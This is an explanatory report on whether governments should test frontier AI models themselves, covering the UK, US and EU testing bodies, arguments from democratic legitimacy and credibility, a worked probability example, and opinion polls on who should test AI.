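# Public trust and democratic legitimacy as reasons for governments to test AI models themselves

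## What government testing of AI models is and why its authority is disputed

In government testing of AI models, a public body's own staff examine what the models can do and how they behave. They mostly test frontier models, the few general-purpose models that are the most capable at a given time, and much of the testing takes place before the public can use them. The United Kingdom and the United States each founded a testing body in 2023, and the European Union has had a legal power to test since August 2026. Developers, the companies that build and release the models, also test them, as do nonprofits, university groups and firms that the developers hire.

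Some supporters of government testing base their case on authority. They argue that a company has an obvious interest in what it reports about its own product, so people have better reason to accept findings from a body that answers to the public. Opponents doubt that governments have or deserve this authority.

### What an evaluation is and what people use it for

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, used to judge the model's risks. A common form in computer security is the "capture the flag" challenge. The tester hides a flag, typically a short string of text, in a computer system and gives the model software tools to explore it. The model passes if it finds the flag, which a program can check without human judgement. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute describes using such challenges extensively.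 It compares a model's results with those of experts, non-experts or other leading models. It also asks specialists to probe a model by hand, a practice known as red teaming, and runs trials that compare people who have the model's help with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. A light, automated round takes one to two weeks including the report, and full expert red teaming can take several weeks.

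A model's score in a capture-the-flag challenge depends a good deal on the tester's judgement. The tester decides which dangers to look for, whom to compare the model with, and how hard to work at drawing out its abilities. When a model fails, it may lack the skill, or the tester may have given it poor tools and instructions. The AI Security Institute admitted that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to find the limit of what a determined attacker might get out of a model, and it thought the science too young for any evaluation to certify a model as safe. Outsiders can seldom repeat the tests, because they do not have the model before its release and some of the test material is too sensitive to publish. It matters who does the testing because outsiders have to take much of the finding on the tester's word.

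Test results most immediately inform the decision to release a model. A developer may strengthen its safeguards after a tester has broken them, or hold the model back. In Britain this decision stays with the developer. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a UK government paper, stated that the new body would take no responsibility for releases and that its evaluations were not pass/fail tests. Regulators can also use results to establish whether a developer has met its legal duties, and ministries can use them to draft new rules. Governments can also use results to warn the public, or the hospitals and banks that would have to defend themselves, that models have acquired a dangerous ability. The claim to special authority matters most for these warnings, because they are effective only if people believe them.

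### Four kinds of tester

Testers differ in where their money comes from, in how they get hold of a model, and in who can call them to account.

| Tester | Who pays | Who grants access to an unreleased model | To whom it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer itself | Nobody: it owns the model | Its board and investors, and regulators where a law applies |
| Commercial contractor | Usually the developer | The developer | Its client, under a contract |
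| Nonprofit or university group | Typically donors, grants or a university | The developer | Its trustees, funders or university |
| Government tester | Taxpayers | The developer by agreement, or the law by compulsion | Ministers or agency heads, and through them a legislature |

The contractor and the nonprofit or university group are both third-party evaluators, meaning testers that are neither the developer nor the government. (The AI Security Institute uses the phrase more widely and counts itself among them.)

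A contractor brings an outside view, but the company it examines is also its customer. This arrangement is spreading. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary pledge called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord describes the external auditor as independent, but the companies hire it themselves, and Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* reports that they later agreed to do so by 31 December 2026.

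Nonprofits and university groups can test AI models without relying on developers' fees, but they need developers' cooperation at least until a model is released, when anyone with an account can try it. Garance Burke's report for the Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), notes that the large developers can limit outside evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations altogether. Government testers don't need developers' fees either, but whether they can get access without developers' cooperation depends on the country.

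### The public bodies and their powers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name on 14 February 2025. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had announced in April 2023. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so a minister answers for it in Parliament. In one paper, the UK government presented it as the first state-backed organisation devoted to the safety of advanced AI in the public interest, and stated that it was not a regulator. The paper did not give it any right to see a model. Leading companies had pledged "priority access" to the Taskforce, and the government said it would seek the same for the institute.

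Its American counterpart has had three names. President Biden created the US AI Safety Institute by executive order in 2023. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That change followed an order that federal agencies drop the words "artificial intelligence", which Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. This report uses CAISI for the body under both later names. On its website, CAISI describes itself as a research unit that reports to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, and states that companies take part "on a voluntary basis".

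CAISI's duties go beyond testing. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* reproduces the list that the department issued in 2025, which includes evaluating cyber, biological and chemical risks and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The office therefore examines the industry's products and also defends the industry abroad. The British institute had a milder version of this double role from the start, since its founders expected its safety work to speed AI adoption in Britain.

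Developers give CAISI access to their models voluntarily. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports agreements with five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) and more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The developers also supply versions with weakened safeguards, so that testers can see what a model could do for someone who had broken its protections. But CAISI's legal position has been insecure. Congress had not yet written the center into statute when a House committee advanced a bill to do so in June 2026, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.

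An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), added a second route for American testing. It told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough in cyber operations to count as "covered". The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House said on 3 August that the framework was final, but did not publish the document or the testing metrics.

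The American AI Security Act, a bill that two members of the House introduced on 10 November 2026, would make government testing mandatory rather than voluntary. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, for a 30-day review that could be extended by another 30 days. They could generally release the model only if they carried out the agency's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. When the article appeared, the bill had only been referred to committee.

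The European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, run evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for evaluating a model. The office may do so to check a developer's compliance when documents have not settled the matter, or to investigate EU-wide risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

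The Commission can demand access to a model through a programming interface, or to its source code, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a developer who refuses faces fines. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, a draft of the detailed procedure also listed the model's weights (the numbers produced in training that make up the model) and the infrastructure the model runs on.

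The Commission may also appoint outside experts to evaluate models on its behalf. It would then commission the tests and judge the results, but its own staff would not run them. Its first formal step under the new powers was lighter than an evaluation. In late August 2026, the AI Office sent developers binding requests for information, some of them about safety, security and independent external evaluations. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that the office can conduct its own evaluation if the answers fall short.

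AISI and CAISI, the two bodies experienced in testing, can test models only when developers invite them, and the body with a right of access is new to the work. This affects the claim to authority, because a tester that a developer can shut out has some reason to stay on good terms with that developer, whoever pays the tester's salaries.

### Two arguments for government testing

The British founding paper contains two arguments for government testing and does not separate them. The technical argument is that governments cannot make good policy on AI unless they understand the technology better than they do now, and that evaluations touching on national security require secret knowledge that only a state holds. The second argument, about authority, is that most evaluations of the strongest systems took place inside the companies and nobody outside could verify them, so the UK government saw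 a role for itself in providing "publicly accountable evaluations", free of commercial pressure.

If a government tested every frontier model and told nobody the results, its officials would learn a great deal, which is all the technical argument requires, but the public would have nothing to believe or disbelieve. The argument from authority requires findings that people can read. The American order of June 2026 comes fairly close to such secrecy, since it calls for a classified process to assess cyber capabilities and promises to share the assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told the Associated Press in November 2026 that decisions about the safety of these models have immense public consequence and that those who make them should explain them in public. The argument from authority also requires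 technical skill, because people have no reason to believe a tester who cannot do the work.

Independence from the developer does not by itself give government tests more authority than other outside tests. The AI Security Institute wrote that outside evaluations often have legitimacy because the evaluator is independent and has no conflict of interest, and it credited this benefit to governments and other outside testers alike. The only extra benefit it claimed for state bodies was their expertise in national security. By that reasoning, a nonprofit with no stake in the outcome has as strong a claim to be believed as a ministry. An argument for giving government findings special standing must therefore rest on something that nonprofits lack, and people usually cite accountability to the public.

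### Trust, credibility, accountability and legitimacy

Suppose a tester reports that a new model cannot help an amateur break into a hospital's network. Trust is the willingness to rely on that report without checking it. Credibility is how much a reader who knows the tester's incentives and skill should believe it. Trust and credibility can differ, because people may trust a well-known tester that has done little to earn it and disregard careful work from a laboratory they have never heard of.

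Accountability is a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to a body that can ask questions and impose consequences. A minister whom a parliamentary committee can summon is accountable in this sense. A company that voluntarily publishes a safety report is being open, which is useful, but it has no duty to publish and can stop at any time.

A tester has normative legitimacy if its claim to judge on the public's behalf is justified, and perceived legitimacy if people accept that claim, whether or not it is justified. A well-liked agency that hid unfavourable results would keep its perceived legitimacy until somebody found out. A new office with a sound mandate and proper oversight may have a justified claim that hardly anyone recognises. An opinion poll can measure trust and perceived legitimacy, but credibility and normative legitimacy depend on the tester's record, its incentives, and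 the terms on which it holds its power.

Opponents raise three objections to the argument from authority. First, governments may politicise the tests by shaping the choice of tests, the findings or their publication for political ends, so the public report would also come from an interested party. Second, governments may lack the people, money and access to test frontier models well, so their findings could be honest but wrong. Third, the public may trust academic, nonprofit or commercial evaluators as much as a government or more, so the state's name would add little. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, told the Associated Press that it is unclear what role remains for the government's own tests if the largest developers, with official encouragement, set up their own evaluation systems or hire outside evaluators.

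## The case from democratic legitimacy and from credibility

The argument from authority combines two claims, that a public body is entitled to judge AI models on everyone's behalf (legitimacy) and that its reports deserve belief (credibility). Either can be true without the other. For example, a town council is entitled to decide what goes into the drinking water even if none of its members understands chemistry, and a chemist's expertise does not entitle them to make that decision for the town.

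### The legitimacy argument

The argument from legitimacy has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The risks of frontier models fall on people who did not agree to bear them.
2. Nobody can judge those risks without making value choices, such as how much danger is tolerable.
3. Value choices of this kind belong to bodies that the public can hold to account.
4. Therefore a public body should test the models.

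The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British body that supports parliaments abroad, used much of this reasoning around the time of Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit. It warned that leaving safety measures to the industry "risks ceding democratic sovereignty" and suggested that legislators consider requiring independent tests for dangerous capabilities. Some developers agree in principle. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) states that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards.

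### Risks that people did not choose

Consent affects who may complain about a harm. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) cites the Roman-law maxim that a person who has consented to something cannot claim damages for it. Someone who asks a chatbot for tax advice accepts some risk of a wrong answer in return for the help. A patient whose operation is cancelled because criminals used a model to break into the hospital's network accepted no such risk, and may never have used AI. The premise about consent is therefore true of cyberattacks and biological weapons, two of the dangers that government testers look for, since most of the harm would fall on bystanders.

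The argument is less decisive than it looks, though. People impose small risks on one another all the time, by driving or lighting a stove, and nobody thinks each of these calls for a public inspection. The argument therefore has to be limited to grave risks whose victims can't bargain with the company. The tests are partly meant to find out whether a given model poses a grave risk, so the argument starts from a suspicion. That is enough to justify testing, but a known hazard would justify more.

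Borders also complicate the argument because, as Scharpf points out, the people who govern and the people who live with the results are no longer the same. When he wrote, the German central bank's interest rates could put people out of work in France, though nobody there had voted for them. A model that a Californian company releases can reach users in Kenya the same day, and the American voters to whom CAISI indirectly answers are a small minority of the people at risk. Kenyans have as good a complaint about lack of consent as Americans do, but for them an American government tester is another foreign organisation they cannot vote out, even if it is more disinterested than the developer.

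### The value choices inside a test

Some philosophers of science argue that values enter into testing itself, and not only into later decisions about what to do with the result. Richard Rudner gave the classic version of this argument, known as the argument from inductive risk, in 1953. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much better evidence that a drug did not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles was free of defects.

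A little arithmetic shows where the value choice enters. Suppose a tester must either issue a warning about a model or stay silent, and that *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous. Suppose also that missing a real danger is *L* times as bad as raising a false alarm. Warning is the better choice when

*p* × *L* > 1 − *p*, which is the same as *p* > 1 / (1 + *L*).

Someone who thinks a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm should warn whenever the probability of danger exceeds 10%, and someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad should warn above 1%. Experiments on the model can't determine the right value of *L*, because *L* reflects how much weight to give the patients in the hospital against the people who would lose by a delay or a needless scare.

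The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything, because they can report the probability and let others choose. On this view, AISI could announce that a model has a 4% chance of being dangerous, and ministers or voters could supply their own *L*. This is good advice, but it does not remove values from the test. Rudner had already replied that announcing a probability is itself an assertion based on incomplete evidence. Heather Douglas added in 2000 that scientists also make value choices much earlier, when they pick their methods and classify their data. In one of her examples, research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. A pathologist who counts the doubtful slides as tumours will miss fewer real dangers but raise more false alarms.

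AI tests produce many ambiguous results. Suppose a model tries fifty times to break into a simulated network and fails every time, but three attempts get most of the way before a fault in the tester's tools stops them. The tester can record a failure and move on to the next model, or spend another two weeks repairing the tools. It can treat the three near misses as a warning sign or as noise. Each choice shifts the balance between false alarms and missed dangers before anyone has calculated a probability.

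So the premise about value choices holds, but it matters less in practice where conventions have already settled many of the small choices. Medical researchers don't debate the ethics of error each time they call a result statistically significant, because their field agreed on a cut-off long ago, but AI testers have few conventions as firm.

### Who can be held to account

The next step in the argument is that bodies the public can hold to account should make these choices. The definition of accountability given earlier matches the one in Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which calls the body that asks the questions a forum. Bovens argues that openness is not enough, because an organisation can publish everything without anyone in particular having the job of scrutinising it.

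Several developers have tried to make up for their lack of accountability by asking the public what it wants. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, describe how Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude, and how Meta piloted citizens' assemblies. They object that in such exercises the company still controls which questions the public may answer and whether to act on the answers. Because people disagree about what the public interest requires, they argue, it matters a good deal who decides and whether the losers can challenge the decision. Effective challenge requires, among other things, a separation of powers and information from a source other than the company. A government tester that published its findings would supply such information, as would a university group that did the same.

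The premise is therefore a reason not to leave the value choices to developers, but it does not show that the state in particular should make them. Bovens's forums include courts, audit offices and professional associations as well as parliaments. A private laboratory would meet every part of his definition if the law required it to explain its methods to a public office and it lost its licence when the explanations were poor. A government department that classifies its results might meet very little of the definition, because a parliamentary committee cannot question findings its members have never seen. The classified process that the American order of June 2026 created for cyber assessments carries this risk.

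A committee with full access to test results still has to understand them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies Bovens's conditions to existing arrangements for governing AI and argues that they all presuppose overseers who can independently evaluate what they oversee. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration's regime for medical devices that use AI as strong on accountability. Manufacturers have to report, advisory committees and Congress ask questions, and the agency can order recalls. Its reviewers can still mostly assess the devices, which do narrow tasks. The ratings are one person's judgement, which Rost offers as hypotheses for others to check, but the point about understanding applies directly to frontier models. A committee without its own expert advisers will not know whether a minister's explanation of a test result is sound.

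### Public tests or public thresholds

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. A legislature could decide which dangers matter, how strong the evidence has to be and which kind of error is worse, and write these decisions into a standard. University laboratories or private firms could then run the tests and compare the results with the standard. An accountable body would have made the value choices without the government doing any of the testing.

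OpenAI's blueprint proposes both arrangements. Once CAISI has enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would also write standards for private assessors and certify them, and they would examine the large developers periodically. But CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, but it would still decide whether to release the model, and it could go ahead without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. This is hard to reconcile with the document's opening principle, because whether the remaining danger is acceptable is the largest value choice, and OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the matter, would leave it to the developer.

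How much legitimacy a tester needs depends on the effect of its findings. Scharpf ties legitimacy to collectively binding decisions, which people have a duty to obey even when they disagree. A finding isn't binding in this sense, since a reader who disbelieves an AISI report breaks no law. The European Commission's AI Office needs much more legitimacy, because it can compel a developer to hand over a model and fine it for refusing. So would the National Security Agency under the American bill of November 2026, which would generally make release conditional on carrying out the agency's recommendations. A warning from AISI falls in between, because it binds nobody, but hospitals and banks may spend a lot of money in response.

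Douglas gives the best reason for the state to do more than set thresholds. No standard can foresee every judgement a tester will have to make. A standard for measuring lead in tap water can specify how to draw the sample and what reading counts as a failure, which leaves the laboratory little to decide. A standard for frontier models could not yet be this specific, given AISI's own view that the science is too young to certify anything as safe. Private testers applying a vague standard would make many of the value choices themselves, and those working for the developer would have a reason to settle doubtful cases in its favour.

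A government can respond by running the tests itself, or by paying private testers from public funds, assigning them to developers and repeating a sample of their work. Either way it needs some people who know how to test, or it will write poor standards and fail to notice when a contractor applies them loosely. The legitimacy argument therefore strongly supports public thresholds and gives reasonable support to some public testing capacity, at least while standards are immature. It does not show that government staff should run every test, or that findings from outside government lack standing.

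### Voters, results and process

Political scientists distinguish several sources of legitimacy, and a public tester may be strong in one and weak in another. Scharpf separates two, following Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Input legitimacy comes from decisions that originate in what citizens want. Output legitimacy comes from decisions that serve citizens' common interest, especially by solving problems they cannot solve individually or through the market. In 2013, Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how well the process between input and output works, whether those who run it are accountable and open about it, and whether outside groups get a hearing.

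The existing testers have little input legitimacy. Ministers set up AISI and a president set up CAISI's predecessor by executive order, so citizens have influenced them only through the general elections that put those politicians in office. Output legitimacy would come from catching dangerous capabilities in time for someone to act. Throughput legitimacy would come from letting developers, critics and independent scientists see the methods, object to them and get an answer.

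Schmidt observes that good results can partly make up for a lack of participation, and participation for mediocre results. A good process makes up for neither, because people will not accept a bad policy just because officials followed sound procedures. But if people see the process as incompetent, corrupt or biased, they come to doubt the participation and the results too, even when those are good. Schmidt (2019), in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?*, therefore calls throughput (the process) indispensable but no substitute for the other two.

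She writes about the European Union, and a small technical office may work differently. Still, the asymmetry probably applies more strongly to a tester, because outsiders can seldom check its results and must judge it by its conduct. An agency that suppressed one report could lose the reputation it had built by catching ten dangerous models.

### Elected control and Majone's reply

This exposes a conflict in the legitimacy argument. Electoral accountability strengthens AISI's claim to act for the public, but a minister can answer to Parliament for AISI only if the minister has some control over it, since questioning someone who can change nothing would be pointless. The minister could use that control to delay an awkward report until after an election, or to ask for gentler wording about a company that has just promised to build a data centre. That possibility gives readers a reason to doubt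 AISI's findings, whether or not officials have ever interfered.

*The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (Majone, 1998) gives the standard reply. Elected politicians hold office for a limited time, their rewards come before the next election, and they cannot bind their successors, so their long-term promises are hard to believe. Majone thinks this is now the main reason governments hand powers to independent agencies. An agency makes the promise credible because it is one step removed from elections. On this reasoning, a promise to publish every test result, no matter whom it embarrasses, is more credible from an agency whose head the minister cannot dismiss.

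Majone argues that a statute should define the task of such agencies, and that they should have to give reasons for their decisions, hold hearings, and submit to review by the courts and supervision by the legislature. He concludes that independence from direct political control "does not mean independence from public accountability". This is compatible with Bovens's definition of accountability, in which the forum can be a court or an audit office as well as a minister. Majone admits that elected politicians can transfer their powers to an agency but not their legitimacy, so the agency has to earn its own by other means.

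He also shows that formal independence may not be enough. The National Rivers Authority, which policed water pollution, was formally separate from the British environment department. But its first head resigned, allegedly because a minister had pressed for lenient treatment of a textile firm near the minister's constituency. In Germany, the economics minister overruled the competition authority's decision against a merger between Daimler-Benz and the aerospace company MBB.

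The German minister reversed a decision, but everyone could still read what the authority had concluded. Pressure of the kind alleged in Britain is hidden and can change the conclusion itself. For AI testing, a government could let ministers publicly overrule a tester's recommendation but forbid them to change its report. Voters could then hold the minister responsible for the decision, and readers could still trust the tester's findings.

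Neither AISI nor CAISI is independent in Majone's sense, because both sit within a departmental chain of command. His American examples also relied on a 1935 Supreme Court ruling that stopped presidents from dismissing commissioners over policy disagreements, a protection that the Trump administration has challenged. Majone's reply is therefore a much stronger defence of a kind of tester that Britain and the United States could build than of the ones they have.

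### The democratic objection to insulated testers

Follesdal and Hix answered Majone in the mid-2000s in *Why there is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*. They accept his case where decisions leave nobody worse off, and they agree that a body such as a food safety agency may be best kept away from politicians "once the laws and other standards are identified". But they object to extending it to decisions that create winners and losers. They argue that these decisions need open debate between rivals for office, partly because people often do not know what they want until they have heard the alternatives.

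They add two points about insulated experts. First, a ruler's legitimacy requires a reliable mechanism for keeping their conduct good, not just good conduct so far. A benevolent ruler who answers to nobody offers no such mechanism. Second, experts who are independent of politicians can still be influenced by industry, because regulators hear constantly from the producers they regulate, and the producers may capture them.

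Both points apply to AI testers, who need the developers' cooperation and might be especially easy to capture. But the condition about laws and standards is a bigger problem for Majone's argument. Standards mostly exist in food safety, but nobody has settled how much help with a cyber attack is too much for an AI model to give, and any answer would create winners and losers. A strict threshold would delay a model that could help hospitals find security holes in their networks, while a lax one would help people attack those hospitals. If a government insulated its tester now, the tester would end up deciding questions that Follesdal and Hix reserve for politics.

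The handbook chapter *Non-majoritarian Institutions and Representation* suggests a narrower role in which insulation is easier to defend. Bodies outside electoral politics fit badly with the idea of democracy as representation, but better with the idea that democracy needs monitors to check power. A tester is a monitor in this sense if it examines powerful companies and reports what it finds, but not if it decides what the public must put up with. This points to a division of labour in which elected politicians publicly choose the dangers and thresholds, and can change them later, while an insulated body runs or supervises the tests and publishes the results. Testers cannot avoid making some small value choices themselves, but they can explain those choices in their reports so that politicians can correct the ones they dislike.

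### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and again in later talks, that people should trust those who deserve it and no one else. To judge who deserves it, they need evidence that a person or institution is honest, competent and reliable at the task in question. O'Neill therefore thinks governments have the wrong aim when they talk of raising public trust, as they often do. An institution should instead try to be trustworthy and give people evidence of it that they can use.

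On O'Neill's view, a campaign that made a careless tester popular would do harm, and a poll that showed low trust in that tester would reflect well on the public. Evidence that helps people judge a tester might include a publication date that ministers cannot move, or a list of past findings that marks which ones later proved wrong. A very long technical annex is less useful because most people could not assess it, even though anyone can read it.

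### What a report is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a trustworthy tester's report should change a reader's mind. The rates below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for AI testers.

Suppose that before any test the chance that a new model has a certain dangerous capability is 20%. A tester reports that it did not find the capability. Then

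P(dangerous | "not found") = P("not found" | dangerous) × 0.2 / [P("not found" | dangerous) × 0.2 + P("not found" | harmless) × 0.8].

Of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous and 800 harmless. An independent tester would report "not found" for 95% of the harmless models (760) and 10% of the dangerous ones (20). Of its 780 "not found" reports, 20 would be wrong, so a model that received one would have a 2.6% chance of being dangerous.

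Suppose the tester has a conflict of interest and doesn't look very hard. It reports "not found" for 98% of the 800 harmless models and 60% of the 200 dangerous ones, which gives 784 correct reassurances and 120 wrong ones. A "not found" report then lowers the reader's estimate of the chance of danger only from 20% to 13.3%.

Finally, suppose that the independent tester works under officials who have a 30% chance of replacing any report with "not found". Of the 200 dangerous models, the officials replace the reports on 60, and the tester misses another 14. Of the 800 harmless models, 772 get a "not found" report. A model with a "not found" report therefore has a 74 in 846 chance of being dangerous, or 8.7%.

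| Tester | "Not found" when harmless | "Not found" when dangerous | Chance of danger after "not found" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 95% | 10% | 2.6% |
| Conflicted | 98% | 60% | 13.3% |
| Independent, with a 30% chance of replacement by officials | 96.5% | 37% | 8.7% |

In this example, political pressure more than triples the danger that remains after a reassuring report, but the report is still more informative than the conflicted tester's. Officials would have to replace about 55% of the reports to make them as uninformative as the conflicted tester's. With different numbers, the conflicted tester's reports could easily be the more informative ones.

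Suspected interference does the same damage as actual interference. A reader who thinks officials are equally likely either to never interfere or to replace 60% of reports should also arrive at 8.7%, even if the officials never interfere. An honest tester therefore gains a good deal from rules that make interference visibly difficult, and the example illustrates O'Neill's point about evidence with numbers.

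The direction of the pressure also matters. If officials only suppress bad news, a report that the capability was found still means an 82% chance of danger, the same as without interference. A "found" report from the conflicted tester is about as credible, at 83%, because that tester seldom raises an alarm about a harmless model. If officials instead turned 30% of reports into "found", perhaps to discredit a foreign competitor, the chance of danger after such a report would fall to 41%. Readers therefore need to know which answer the people around the tester would have preferred.

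The calculation does not depend on whether the tester is publicly owned. A government tester that missed 60% of dangerous models because it could not hire good staff would be no more credible than the conflicted tester with the same error rates. A university group under no pressure, with the independent tester's error rates, would leave the reader's estimate at 2.6%. Public ownership can affect credibility only by changing how well the tester works and how much pressure it faces, and it could improve or worsen either.

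The calculation also cannot settle the question of legitimacy. After the independent tester's reassuring report, the odds are 38 to 1 that the model is harmless. Under the rule for warnings given earlier, someone who thinks a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm should accept no warning, while someone who thinks it is 50 times as bad should still want one, even if they agree on every fact about the model and the tester. A better test might lead them to the same answer in this case, but it could not determine whose weighting should apply to everyone else.

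## What opinion polls say about who should test AI

Polls can show whether people would accept a government tester, but few pollsters have asked who should test AI models. Most have asked related questions, such as who should set the rules or whom people trust to manage the technology. In American polls, the share of respondents who choose the government ranges from about 20% to over 60%, depending on the question.

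### Who should run the tests

In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology, asked US adults who should test AI systems for safety before their release. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company. These shares add up to 157%, so people could evidently give more than one answer. At least 20% must have chosen both independent experts and the government, and as many as 48% could have. The result therefore doesn't show that people want to keep the government out, but about half didn't choose it even though they could have done so alongside other answers.

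The polling firm Deltapoll interviewed about 1,100 adults in each of nine countries for the *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, sponsored by the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The interviews took place between 9 and 13 October 2023, a few weeks before the government opened AISI. In Britain, 76% agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI, and 62% said they would support "a government-backed AI safety institute" that did so. Both figures were lowest in Japan, at 59% and 51%, and support for the institute was highest in Italy, at 65%. If the same Britons answered both questions, at least 38% approved of both kinds of tester. The answers probably reflect a general liking for tests more than a considered preference for the state, because nobody had to choose between the two testers and the government was about to found such an institute.

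American support for outside testing of AI was very high in 2026. Verasight's self-funded *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) polled 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June. It found that 89% supported making companies submit their most powerful systems to "independent, third-party evaluators before deployment", and 89% wanted companies to publish their safety-test results. In a Quinnipiac University poll released around the time of the White House accord, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, according to the Egyptian news outlet Elbalad's report *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

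Neither pollster offered the government as the tester. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes closer to doing so. The institute, which polls Americans about the risks of advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June 2026. It found 71% in favour of mandatory safety testing before release and 13% against, but only 59% in favour of federal national-security testing and 23% against. Mentioning the federal government may have reduced support, but so may the narrower purpose. About two-thirds of Democrats and of Republicans would authorise the federal AI testing office.

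### The government against the companies

Some pollsters have asked people to choose between the government and the developers. Verasight asked, "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" In response, 30% chose the US government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

"The model" was almost certainly Claude Fable 5. On 12 June 2026, six days before the survey, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, and the company responded by disabling both for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The models had been on the market for three days (eWeek, *Anthropic vs Washington*). The department relaxed the controls about two weeks later, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models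 are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) links the question to this kind of dispute, but the published questionnaire doesn't describe it, so readers can't tell what respondents knew about the case.

The 30% sided with the government in a dispute that involved the government itself. They were not expressing confidence in CAISI's tests, although CAISI belongs to the same department. About 68% of the people who took a side preferred the government, but fewer than half of the sample took one.

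Verasight also asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. Forty-nine percent chose the government, 15% chose the companies and 35% were not sure. A later summary, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), puts the companies at 16%. The answer favouring the companies included a reason, "since they understand the technology better than regulators", and the answer favouring the government did not, so slanted wording is unlikely to explain the government's lead.

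Other forced-choice questions gave similar results. The AI Policy Institute found that likely voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. They also preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review, by 65% to 22%. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults that ended on 20 September 2026, most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

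### The government among other institutions

The government does much worse when experts are among the alternatives. Anthropic (2026) published the largest of these surveys, for which YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Of these, 43% trusted independent experts to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 20% trusted the federal government, 20% international bodies, 19% state and local government, and 15% AI companies. Anthropic had no obvious reason to want developers to come last, but it advocates mandatory independent testing, and the figure for experts suits that policy.

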